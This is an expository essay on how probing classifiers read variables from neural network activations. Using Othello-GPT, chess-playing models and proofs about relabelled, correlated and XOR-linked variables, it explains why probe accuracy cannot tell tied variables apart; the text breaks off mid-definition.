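# Correlated variables and what a probe has found inside a neural network

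## What a probe measures and when two variables look the same to it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a neural network's internal activity. The variable might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a sentence or the contents of a square on a game board. Training sets the network's weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the internal activity represents, and they use probes to test their guesses. If two variables nearly always agree in the data, or if one follows from the other, a probe for either can score well, and you can't tell from the score which one the network encodes.

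### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes new lists on. In a language model, the input is a sequence of words or word fragments, and every layer produces one list for each position in the sequence. The list for one input, one layer and one position is called an activation. For example, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It has eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation, so at any point in a game there are eight activations, one per layer. Looking at the 512 numbers one by one seldom helps, because single units in a network often respond to several kinds of things at once (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open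 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A probe therefore takes the whole list as its input.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many inputs and stores the activation h at a chosen layer for each. Each activation gets a label z from an outside source, such as a person who marks a word's part of speech or a program that replays a board game to work out what is on a given square. The researcher then fits the probe to predict z from h, adjusting only the probe's weights and keeping the network frozen.

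The simplest probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes it as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. For a choice among categories, g is usually the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 for "empty", "black" and "white" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training nudges W and b, over and over, in whatever direction raises the probability of the correct labels. All a linear probe can do is take weighted sums of the activation. If it succeeds, the variable lies open to about the simplest reading there is.

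A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between. The version that Li and colleagues used is

ŷ = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

Here W₂ takes several weighted sums of the activation, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ takes weighted sums of the results. This lets the probe compute things that no single weighted sum can. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and the label is whether they differ. No weighted sum of a and b, with any cut-off, gets all four combinations right. But ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals 2 when they differ and 0 when they agree, so a probe with two hidden units can get every case right. The probe can therefore compute whether a and b differ even if the network never does.

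### What held-out accuracy means

A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on examples kept out of training. Li and colleagues split their pairs of activation and label at random, trained on 80 per cent and reported error rates on the other 20. The held-out score shows whether the probe found a regularity that carries over to fresh examples from the same source. But if two variables go together in the training part, they also go together in a held-out part chosen at random, so a good score does not rule out that the probe has mistaken one variable for the other.

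A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with what one could get without the trained network. *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method by Belinkov (2021), illustrates the problem by asking whether a made-up score of 87.8 is high or low. In the Othello data, a probe that always answers "empty" is right 52.95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to a copy of the network with random weights, and these were right on 71.1 to 73.3 per cent of squares, depending on the layer, because even a random network passes along some information about the moves it receives. An accuracy of 72 per cent on this task would therefore be no evidence that training had produced anything.

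The probe itself can also inflate the score. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomised labels that they could reproduce only by memorising. They called the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low, which suggests that some of the nonlinear probes' success came from the probes and not from the representations. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the more general point that a probe's performance depends on both the representation and the observer fitted to it.

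If a probe passes these checks, a high score is evidence that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the variable. Belinkov formalizes this as an estimate of the mutual information between the two. A low score is less conclusive, because either the activation lacks the information or the probe is too simple to extract it.

### Decodable, encoded, used

There are three separate questions about a probed variable. The first is whether it is decodable, meaning that some probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activation better than the comparisons above. The second is which variable the network encodes, among the candidates that would explain the probe's success. The third is whether the network uses that variable to produce its output.

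Probing shows only whether a variable can be decoded, though people have often read it as answering all three questions. A variable can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. Belinkov describes work in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models.

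To determine which variable a network encodes, we also have to ask which variable it uses, partly because of what "encode" means. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use a modest notion of representation, in which an internal state carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) likewise hold that calling brain activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. On both accounts, a network can contain information about a variable without representing it. We also need to ask about use because, when two variables move together in every available example, the stored activations and their labels may contain nothing that distinguishes them. The remaining evidence is how the activations affect what the network does next.

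In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network is running to see how the output changes. If they change the part of the activation that supposedly holds a variable, and the output changes as expected for that variable but not for a rival one, the result is evidence for the first variable and against the rival.

### Three kinds of tie

How hard it is to separate two candidates depends on what ties them together.

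Some pairs of variables are one-to-one relabellings of each other. For example, F = 1.8C + 32, so a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa, for every input. Asking which of the two a network encodes is nearly meaningless, because they carry the same information. It is sometimes possible, though, to tell which format the network uses. The side of a square and its area also determine each other, but the area is a nonlinear function of the side, so a linear probe may fit one noticeably better than the other.

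In other pairs, one variable is a function of the other and some context. Suppose a railway runs north and south along a coast, with the sea to the east. A passenger facing forwards sits on the left or right of the carriage, and also on the sea side or the land side. The sea side is on the right going north and on the left going south, so each description can be worked out from the other only if the direction of travel is known. Let s = +1 for a right-hand seat and −1 for a left-hand one, d = +1 for north and −1 for south, and m = +1 for the sea side and −1 for the land side. Then m = s × d and s = m × d, so (s, d) and (m, d) hold the same information and are reparameterizations of each other.

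This kind of tie is easy to miss. If trains run equally often in both directions and passengers choose seats without regard to direction, s and m agree exactly half the time, so the two labels are uncorrelated. Yet an activation that carries the side of the carriage and the direction of travel also implicitly carries the side the sea is on. A linear probe cannot compute the product s × d, but a probe with a hidden layer can, as it did for a and b above, because computing the product of two such numbers is equivalent to checking whether they differ. Similarly, in Othello-GPT, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is together determine the disc's colour.

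The context can also be the same in every example. If someone collects only northbound journeys, the right-hand side is always the sea side, and the two variables look like different names for the same thing. A southbound journey would show that they are distinct. So for any correlation, it is useful to ask whether it holds by definition or only in the examples collected.

The most familiar case is a strong but imperfect correlation. Rain and open umbrellas usually go together, but some people use umbrellas against the sun, and some walk through rain without one. Suppose that in a set of street photographs the two agree in 97 pictures out of 100. If the activations of an image network reflected umbrellas and nothing else about the weather, a probe for rain could still reach 97 per cent accuracy by reading umbrellas. Only the other three pictures, where rain and umbrellas disagree, could distinguish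 the two candidates. A researcher can collect more of these disagreement cases, whereas none exist when one variable is a relabelling of the other. When a context variable links the candidates, there may be many disagreement cases, but a probe that can combine either candidate with the context gets them right whichever one the activations reflect. For some pairs and some probes, one can prove that the scores must be equal.

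### The same difficulty in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced the same problems earlier. Since the early 2000s, they have trained classifiers to identify what a person is seeing or doing from patterns of brain activity, a practice they call decoding. The method is nearly the same as probing, with recorded brain activity in place of activations and experimental conditions in place of labels. Part of the data is also held out for testing.

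Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, trace much of the confusion about decoding to a mixture of two aims, prediction and understanding the brain. Any dependable signal will do for prediction, but the source of the signal matters for understanding the brain. Their example is a 2006 competition in which teams predicted, from brain scans, how people rated segments of a film. The winners were data scientists who said they knew little about the brain. Many of the measurement points their classifier relied on lay in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, and in other regions that typically reflect physiological noise. Hebart and Baker think the classifier may have picked up head movement and similar disturbances that happened to correlate with the ratings. For anyone who wants to understand the brain, such a signal is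 a confound, however reliably it accompanies the variable of interest.

Ritchie and colleagues go further and argue that successful decoding is not strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. Their best example comes from the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists have a fairly good idea of how cells encode the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from scans of that region, but it is unclear what signal they use. The scanner's measurement points are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation. The signal might come from uneven sampling of those columns, from a bias in how the region maps the visual field, or from responses to the edges of the stimulus. All three vary with orientation in the experiments. So even when the region represents the variable that the classifier predicts, the classifier may be using something else.

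Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a related but narrower warning, which concerns a classifier's weights rather than its score. In their example, one measurement channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels weights of equal magnitude, although the second contains none of the signal. How strongly each channel covaries with the signal the classifier extracts shows where that signal is present, and here the heartbeat channel does not covary with it at all. Similarly, the direction along which a linear probe reads a variable best need not be the direction along which the variable changes the activation.

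Researchers who study artificial networks avoid part of this trouble. Their recordings contain no heartbeat signal, they can read every activation exactly, and they can rerun the network on any input. But the correlations between variables come from the data and the task, so better recording doesn't reduce them.

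## Othello-GPT: one board, two encodings

The best-known case of two tied variables comes from Othello-GPT. In 2022 Li and colleagues found that this network tracks a board it is never shown. They concluded that it represents the board nonlinearly, because linear probes for black and white discs failed. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) showed that linear probes do work on the same network if discs are classed by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by whether they are black or white.

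### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, play on an 8 × 8 board. At the start two black and two white discs fill the four centre squares, and Black moves first. On each turn a player places a disc of their own colour on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of the player's discs along a row, column or diagonal, and every trapped disc then changes colour. For example, if four neighbouring squares along a line hold a black disc, two white discs and nothing, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player who can't trap anything loses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

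A disc can change colour many times in a game, and one move can turn over discs several squares away. So you can't get the current board from a list of who played where without working out which discs each move flipped.

Legality also depends on whose turn it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted illegal moves by the rule they break, and one class contains moves that would have been legal on the opponent's turn. But if you turned over every disc and also gave the turn to the other player, the same squares would be legal. So to find the legal moves, you need to know which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, and you don't need to know which of you is Black.

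### The first probes

Othello-GPT gets less information than a blindfolded player. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four central squares, and a game is a sequence of up to 60 of them. The input doesn't include the colours, the rules or the layout of the board, so the network even has to learn which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games generated by picking legal moves at random, so the training rewards legal moves whether or not they are good.

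On new games the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent. These figures count only the top choice. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and found that it grows during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

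Li and colleagues then replayed each game to label every square black, white or empty, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations after each layer. The best linear probe, after the third layer, was wrong on 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the linear probes on a network with random weights. The error of the nonlinear probes fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh. On the random network it stayed between 25.4 and 26.4 per cent, so the probe's hidden layer could not simply work out the board from what a random network preserves of the moves.

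The team also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, and its results were weaker throughout. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the nonlinear probes' lowest error was 9.4 per cent. The probing results below concern the network trained on random games.

Li and colleagues concluded from these results that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form. They also edited the board state inside the network and saw its predicted moves change accordingly, which made it hard to dismiss the nonlinear probe's result as an artefact. But their conclusion from the probes depends on black, white and empty being the right labels. A network that linearly encodes some other variable, from which the nonlinear probe's hidden layer can compute colour, would produce the same pair of probe results.

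The conclusion mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability researchers assume that networks store features as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum is enough to read one off. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. Nanda reports, at second hand, that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing colour from something linear underneath. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the network's representation was truly nonlinear.

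### A neuron that changes its meaning

Nanda spent about 20 hours on the network and began with its individual neurons. Some fired on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to follow a rule that depended on whether the move was odd or even. On odd moves, when Black is to play, it responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even moves it responded to the same two squares with the colors swapped.

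From the point of view of the player to move, this neuron has one meaning, that the disc on D1 is theirs and the disc on E2 is mine. Described by colour, it switches between two meanings every turn. Nanda, who numbers the columns from 0, later found a further condition, that C0 is empty. The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so together the conditions mean that a move on C0 is legal because it would trap the disc on D1. A network that used colours would need separate detectors for Black and White, while one that uses mine and theirs needs only one detector for both players.

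One neuron is thin evidence for how a network encodes 64 squares. But it suggested an experiment on the whole board.

### Odd moves and even moves

Nanda trained three linear probes on the activations after layer 6, one on odd moves, one on even moves and one on all moves. The labels were still black, white and empty. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network seemed to behave strangely, and notes that this probably made the task somewhat easier than Li's. The odd and even probes were both nearly perfect.

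This does not yet favour either encoding. Black is always to play on odd moves, so "black" and "mine" label the same discs. A probe trained only on these moves would succeed whether the activations encoded colour or ownership.

Testing the odd probe on even moves can distinguish the two encodings. If the network encodes colour, the direction that marks black discs on odd moves should also mark them on even moves, and the odd probe should work there unchanged. If it encodes ownership, the direction marks the discs of the player to move, which are white on even moves. The odd probe should then label white discs black and black discs white, and swapping the two labels should correct it.

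In a test on 100 games, or about 5,000 moves, Nanda found that the odd probe's black and white answers had to be swapped for it to work on even moves. With the swap, it worked fairly well, though it was less accurate in the corners of the board. Nanda also compared the two probes' weights. For each square, subtracting a probe's weights for white from its weights for black gives a direction, and the odd probe's direction was nearly the exact negative of the even probe's.

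Suppose the weighted sum along some direction is +3 when the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −3 when it belongs to the opponent. On odd moves +3 means black, and on even moves it means white, so a single linear probe cannot read colour from the sum across all moves. A probe with a hidden layer can still get the colour by combining the sum with whose turn it is. Nanda suspected that the successful nonlinear probe did this by computing whether exactly one of "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" is true. This was speculation, and Nanda did not analyse the probe to check it, but it accounts for both of Li's results without assuming that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

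### Accuracy layer by layer

In the follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the separate odd and even probes with one linear probe per layer, trained on all moves. They changed the labels so that black discs were "mine" on odd steps and "yours" on even steps, and white discs were the reverse. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 held-out games. The rows are successive points in the network, numbered as in the paper.

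| Point in the network | Linear probe, colour labels | Nonlinear probe, colour labels | Linear probe, mine/yours labels | Linear probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
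| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

The linear colour probe stays at about 75 per cent from row 1 onwards. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but assigned colours at random would also score about 75. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-scores these probes, also finds that a linear colour probe recovers at most which player placed each disc, without the flips. The mine/yours probe reaches 99.6 per cent, higher than the nonlinear colour probe, although it can only take weighted sums.

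The layer numbering probably isn't the same in every column of this table. Before the first layer, an activation carries only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which can't be enough to get 90.9 per cent of the board right. Nanda and colleagues report that at that point their probe tells empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8 per cent of the time, and sorting squares into empty, mine and yours can't be more accurate than that. So the first mine/yours figure most likely comes from the end of layer 1. The nonlinear colour figures, however, match Li's if row 1 means the end of layer 1 (88.6 against 88.7 per cent). Moving the mine/yours figures down one row would shrink their lead over the nonlinear colour figures but not remove it, leaving 90.9 against 88.6 per cent after layer 1 and 99.4 against 98.7 after layer 6.

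A sensible minimum baseline is 61.8 per cent, the accuracy of always answering with the most common content of each square at each step. The scores on the random network, 34 to 37 per cent, are no better than picking one of three answers blindly, though a properly fitted probe should at least match a constant answer. The mine/yours probe also easily beats a more demanding baseline, Li's linear probes on a random network, which were right more than 71 per cent of the time.

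Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network on random games and repeated the comparison. Linear probes for colour scored between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent at every layer. Linear probes for mine/yours scored 90.8 per cent after layer 1, 98.3 after layer 4 and 99.5 from layer 6 on. These figures are close to the earlier ones, so the result does not depend on one particular set of trained weights. They also trained smaller networks, and found that probes could read mine/yours about as well after the first layer of a small network as after the first layer of a large one. Their smallest network, with one layer, still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time.

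Both groups also looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Some heads attend only to every second move, so they collect either the current player's moves or the opponent's. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, almost every head in layers 3 and 4 does this. You would expect this pattern if the network sorts discs by owner, but it isn't proof, because discs are often flipped and then no longer belong to the player who placed them.

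The network also seems to track which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these discs, and it reached an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The flipped discs always belong to the player who has just moved, so this label doesn't refer to black or white either.

### What a pass does to the labels

Nanda and colleagues assigned all of these mine/yours labels by step parity, treating odd steps as Black's and even steps as White's without looking up who was to move. This is right as long as the players alternate, but a player with no legal move must pass, and whether the labels stay right after that depends on whether the move list includes passes.

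The game records have no entry for a pass. The program that replays them receives a list of squares and works out the colours itself. Karvonen's repository *chess_llm_interpretability* contains a copy of this program, derived from Li's code. For each square, the program first tries a disc of the player due to move. If that disc would trap nothing, it treats the turn as a pass and tries the other colour. Nanda describes a spare vocabulary item, number 0, as standing for a pass, but that doesn't fit this program or the 60-word vocabulary that Li and colleagues describe. The item may just pad games that end early.

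After a pass, step parity no longer matches the side to move. If Black plays move 41, White can't move, and Black plays move 42 as well, then move 43 is White's even though it is an odd move. Labels based on parity give every disc on the board the wrong owner from the moment of the pass until another pass corrects them. Using the program's own record of whose turn it is would remove most of these errors, but not all. The program detects a pass only when it processes the next move, so right after move 41 its record still lists White as the player to move.

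How much this affects the table depends on how common passes are, which Nanda and colleagues don't report. Their best probe disagrees with the parity labels on only 0.4 per cent of squares. If the network switched to the true side to move after a pass, the probe would get nearly every occupied square wrong in the affected positions, so these would have to be very rare in the test games. Alternatively, the network's encoding may also follow parity, and the network may handle passes in some other way. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Passes are most likely late in the game, when few empty squares are left, so the earlier probes that skipped the last five moves would have missed many of them.

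A player passes when they have no legal move, so a network that always predicted a move for the next player in turn would be wrong at every pass. If passes are at all common in Li's validation games, an error rate of 0.01 per cent means that the network somehow detects them, however it encodes the board.

### The same question in chess

Chess has no passes, so step parity always matches the side to move. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained networks like Othello-GPT on written records of chess games, which they read one character at a time. The probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, making 13 classes. Karvonen reported that the chess network also encodes pieces as "my" and "their" instead of white and black, and guessed that it learns one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both players.

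The evidence for this is a single comparison in the technical notes at the end of the post. A linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on activations at every move, got 86 per cent of squares right, while the mine/theirs probes scored 98.0 to 99.2 per cent, depending on the network. Karvonen did not relabel the pieces, so this does not repeat the Othello result. Like Nanda at first, Karvonen trained one probe only on positions where White is to move and another only on positions where Black is. For the White probe, "mine" is always white and "theirs" always black, so its labels are equivalent to colour labels. The comparison therefore shows only that a probe does worse when it has to cover both kinds of position at once.

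A player-relative encoding would produce that drop, but so could other things. In the written record, the character just before White's move is a full stop and the character before Black's is a space. The network may arrange its activations differently at different characters, and a probe that covers both would then do worse even if the network encoded colour. Nanda's test on Othello avoided this problem because the odd probe failed on even moves in a specific way and worked again once its answers were swapped. Karvonen's post gives no such transfer score. The 86 per cent is also hard to compare with Othello's 75, since chess pieces never change colour and many stay on their own side of the board for much of the game.

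In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) cites the finding of Nanda and colleagues, takes the encoding as settled, and trains one group of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes classify 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in 10,000 new games, against about 75 per cent for probes on networks with random weights. The paper has no white/black probe over all moves, so the 86 per cent from the post remains the only direct comparison.

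Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied the chess network and Othello-GPT with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation from a few components at a time. They found that the components typically describe the board relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". This is useful evidence because the autoencoders were trained without labels that could have favoured one encoding, though the paper doesn't report how often the pattern holds. To keep their measurements simple, they used only activations from just before White's move. At those positions a white piece is always "mine" and a black one always "theirs", so the linear probes' scores of 0.98 for chess and 0.99 for Othello would be the same with either set of labels.

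## Why accuracy cannot choose between tied variables

Renaming a probe's labels can't change the score it can reach, and you can prove this without an experiment. For example, "white" and "mine" are two names for the same label just before White's move. Similar arguments apply to variables that agree only most of the time, and to variables like disc colour and ownership, which you can convert into each other only if you know whose turn it is.

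### When one variable renames the other

Suppose that a variable B is a one-to-one relabelling of a variable A, meaning that a single rule turns each value of A into its own value of B for every item in the data.

The last step of any probe for A, linear or nonlinear, has one row of weights for each label and produces one probability for each label. Renaming the rows according to the rule turns the probe into one for B. For every activation, the new probe gives the renamed label the same probability that the old probe gave the original label, so the two probes have the same loss on every item and get the same items right. The renaming also works in reverse, so the best probes for A and B do equally well. Training a probe for A and a probe for B from different random weights may still give slightly different scores, but so may training two probes for A.

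The usual checks don't help either, because a constant answer, a probe on a network with random weights and a probe on randomised labels all score the same for A as for B. More data from the same source won't help, because the rule tying A to B holds there too.

The rule only has to hold in the data being used, so the proof fully applies to "black" and "mine" in a data set of odd-numbered Othello moves.

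A linear probe for one numerical variable carries over to another only if you can convert between the variables by rescaling and shifting. This conversion works for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but not for the side of a square and its area.

### When two variables usually agree

Suppose A and B have the same possible values and agree in a fraction r of cases. A probe that always outputs B correctly is right about A exactly when the two agree, so its accuracy on A is r.

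If r is 0.95, A and B agree on 950 of 1,000 test items and disagree on 50. One network's activations carry B perfectly but carry no information about A beyond what B gives. Another network's activations carry A, but with enough noise that a probe gets 5 per cent of items wrong at random. In both cases the researcher trains the probe on labels for A.

| What the probe picks up | Right on the 950 items where A and B agree | Right on the 50 items where they disagree | Overall |
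|---|---|---|---|
| B, without error | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| A, with 5% noise | about 902 | about 48 | 95% |

The probes' overall scores are equal and would stay equal with a million test items. But on the disagreement cases one probe is always wrong and the other is right about 95 per cent of the time, so fifty such cases are plenty to tell the probes apart.

In general, if a probe's accuracy is a on the agreement cases and d on the disagreement cases, its overall accuracy is

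r × a + (1 − r) × d

With r at 0.95, the disagreement cases can change total accuracy by at most five points. A probe could score 97 per cent by being right 97 per cent of the time on both kinds of case, or by being always right where A and B agree and right only 40 per cent of the time where they don't. A paper has to report d separately to distinguish these two probes.

Papers often report the correlation between tied variables instead of their rate of agreement, r. For two yes/no variables that are each true half the time, the correlation is 2r − 1, so 95 per cent agreement is a correlation of 0.9.

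Ties like this are common in language. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may partly be detecting frequency. *Probing the Probes* (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies only on correlated variables, using linear probes for visual concepts such as stripes or buildings. Across 148 concepts, standard probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy, while probes trained without any examples of the target concept still averaged 74 per cent on it. The seven-point gap is an average and may be much larger for some concepts than for others, but a probe can clearly score well on a concept without having learned it.

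### When a third variable links the two

Disc colour and ownership in Othello are tied through whose turn it is. Let M be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let P be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let C be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then C = M × P. Multiplying two-valued variables like these is the same as the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"), apart from the choice of which outcome to call +1.

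The simplest activation that carries M and P has just two numbers, one for each. Suppose the four possible activations are equally common.

| M | P | Situation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | mine, Black to move | +1 (black) |
| −1 | +1 | yours, Black to move | −1 (white) |
| +1 | −1 | mine, White to move | −1 (white) |
| −1 | −1 | yours, White to move | +1 (black) |

All three variables average zero, so the covariance of M with C is the average of M × C. Going down the table, the products are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which average zero. The products P × C are +1, −1, +1 and −1, which also average zero. So neither number in the activation has any linear relation to colour, although together they determine it.

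A linear probe for colour computes a score s = w₁M + w₂P + b and turns it into a probability that the disc is black. When w₁, w₂ and b are all zero, this probability is one half for every disc. The slope of the training loss with respect to w₁ is then −½ times the average of M × C, which is zero. The slopes for w₂ and b are zero for the same reason. The loss of a linear probe is bowl-shaped, so it is lowest where all the slopes are zero. Training therefore ends with a probe that gives every disc a probability of one half and has an accuracy of 50 per cent.

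Some lines do better than the one that training finds. The rule "black if M + P is greater than 1, otherwise white" gets the first three of the four rows right. No line gets all four right. To call the first and last rows black, the probe needs w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. To call the middle rows white, it needs −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ − w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. Training doesn't find the three-out-of-four line because it minimises the loss, not the number of errors, and by the bowl argument every other line has a higher loss than the all-zero one.

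A probe fitted only on the two rows where Black is to move learns to read M, because C equals M there, and it gets both rows right. On the two rows where White is to move, C equals −M, so the same probe gets both wrong. Nanda saw nearly this pattern with the odd and even probes, and called the case "pathological" for linear probes fitted to all moves.

The example assumes that the activation holds M and P and nothing computed from them. One extra number can change the result. Let u equal 1 when a disc is mine and Black is to move, and 0 otherwise. Then

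C = 4u − M − P − 1

which you can check against the four rows. Colour is now a weighted sum, and a linear probe reads it perfectly. A network might produce a unit like u for some purpose that has nothing to do with colour. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses whether language models hold such combinations for many pairs of features, and one explanation it considers is that they arise by accident, as a by-product of other useful computation. So if a linear probe for colour does succeed, that doesn't show that the network uses colour. In Othello-GPT the linear colour probes do badly at every layer, which suggests that few units like u exist there.

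### Why measured colour probes do better than 50 per cent

Linear colour probes on Othello-GPT score between 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the four-row example. Most of the difference comes from empty squares, which the example leaves out.

After t moves, 4 + t of the 64 squares hold a disc, so an average of 30 squares, or 47 per cent, are empty over the first 59 moves of a full game. Always answering "empty" is therefore right about 47 per cent of the time and wrong about 53 per cent. Li and colleagues give the error rate of that answer as 52.95 per cent in their main text but 47 per cent in a footnote. The count of discs supports the main text.

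A linear probe can easily identify empty squares. Each move names the square it fills, and a filled square never becomes empty again, so whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, as Li and colleagues note. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy as soon as the first layer's attention heads had run. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every occupied one would score about 73.5 per cent, so the measured probes get the colour right on only about 53 to 62 per cent of occupied squares.

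Those few points above chance may arise because the four situations in the table aren't equally common. Every move adds a disc for the player who makes it and flips at least one of the opponent's, so the player to move is behind on average. After the opening move, for example, Black has four discs and White, who moves next, has one. Discs are therefore somewhat more likely to be white when Black is to move, which gives P a small covariance with colour that a linear probe can use.

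A probe may also be able to detect who placed each disc. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, and many others keep their first colour for a while, so who placed a disc partly predicts its colour. This would fit the finding in *How High Is 0.6?* that a linear colour probe recovers at most who placed each disc. An activation that records "Black placed this" helps such a probe directly, but one that records "I placed this" has the same problem as M, because it must also be multiplied by P. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that pick out the mover's own moves or the opponent's, which would produce the second kind of activation. I know of no experiment that measures how much of the extra accuracy comes from each of these two sources.

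### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Accuracy is a crude measure, so one might hope to do better by asking how much information the activations hold about each candidate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is what probing should estimate. For a variable T and an activation R, the mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

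H(T), the entropy of T, measures how uncertain you are about T before you see the activation, and H(T | R) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes/no variable that is true half the time, H(T) is one bit. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information R carries about T. Better probes give tighter bounds, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

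Mutual information doesn't change when you relabel either variable one-to-one. The uncertainty about a temperature with finitely many possible readings is the same in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, both before and after you see the activation R. The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on R can increase its information about T. A reversible calculation can't decrease that information either, because undoing the calculation would then increase it.

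In the four-row example, the activation (M, P) holds one bit about ownership and one bit about colour, although neither M nor P alone holds any information about colour. A network that stored (C, P) instead would also hold one bit about ownership and one bit about colour. An ideal estimate of mutual information gives the same values for the two networks, however much data you collect.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the same inequality. If no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, the language model they study, you could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. They consider this a mild assumption, and it implies that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They argue that you would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. The argument applies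 even more clearly to Othello, because the list of moves determines the colour and owner of every disc. Even a network with random weights would hold all the information about the board, as long as it never gave two games the same activations.

Real probes are imperfect. One study estimated how much information about a word's part of speech BERT's activations add to a baseline with one fixed vector per word. The true gain can't be negative, but the estimate was zero or below in six of eleven languages, because training the probes on limited data left errors larger than the gain.

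### What a limited probe can distinguish

To separate the two Othello networks you have to restrict what the probe may compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that includes such a restriction. Choose a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is

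I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

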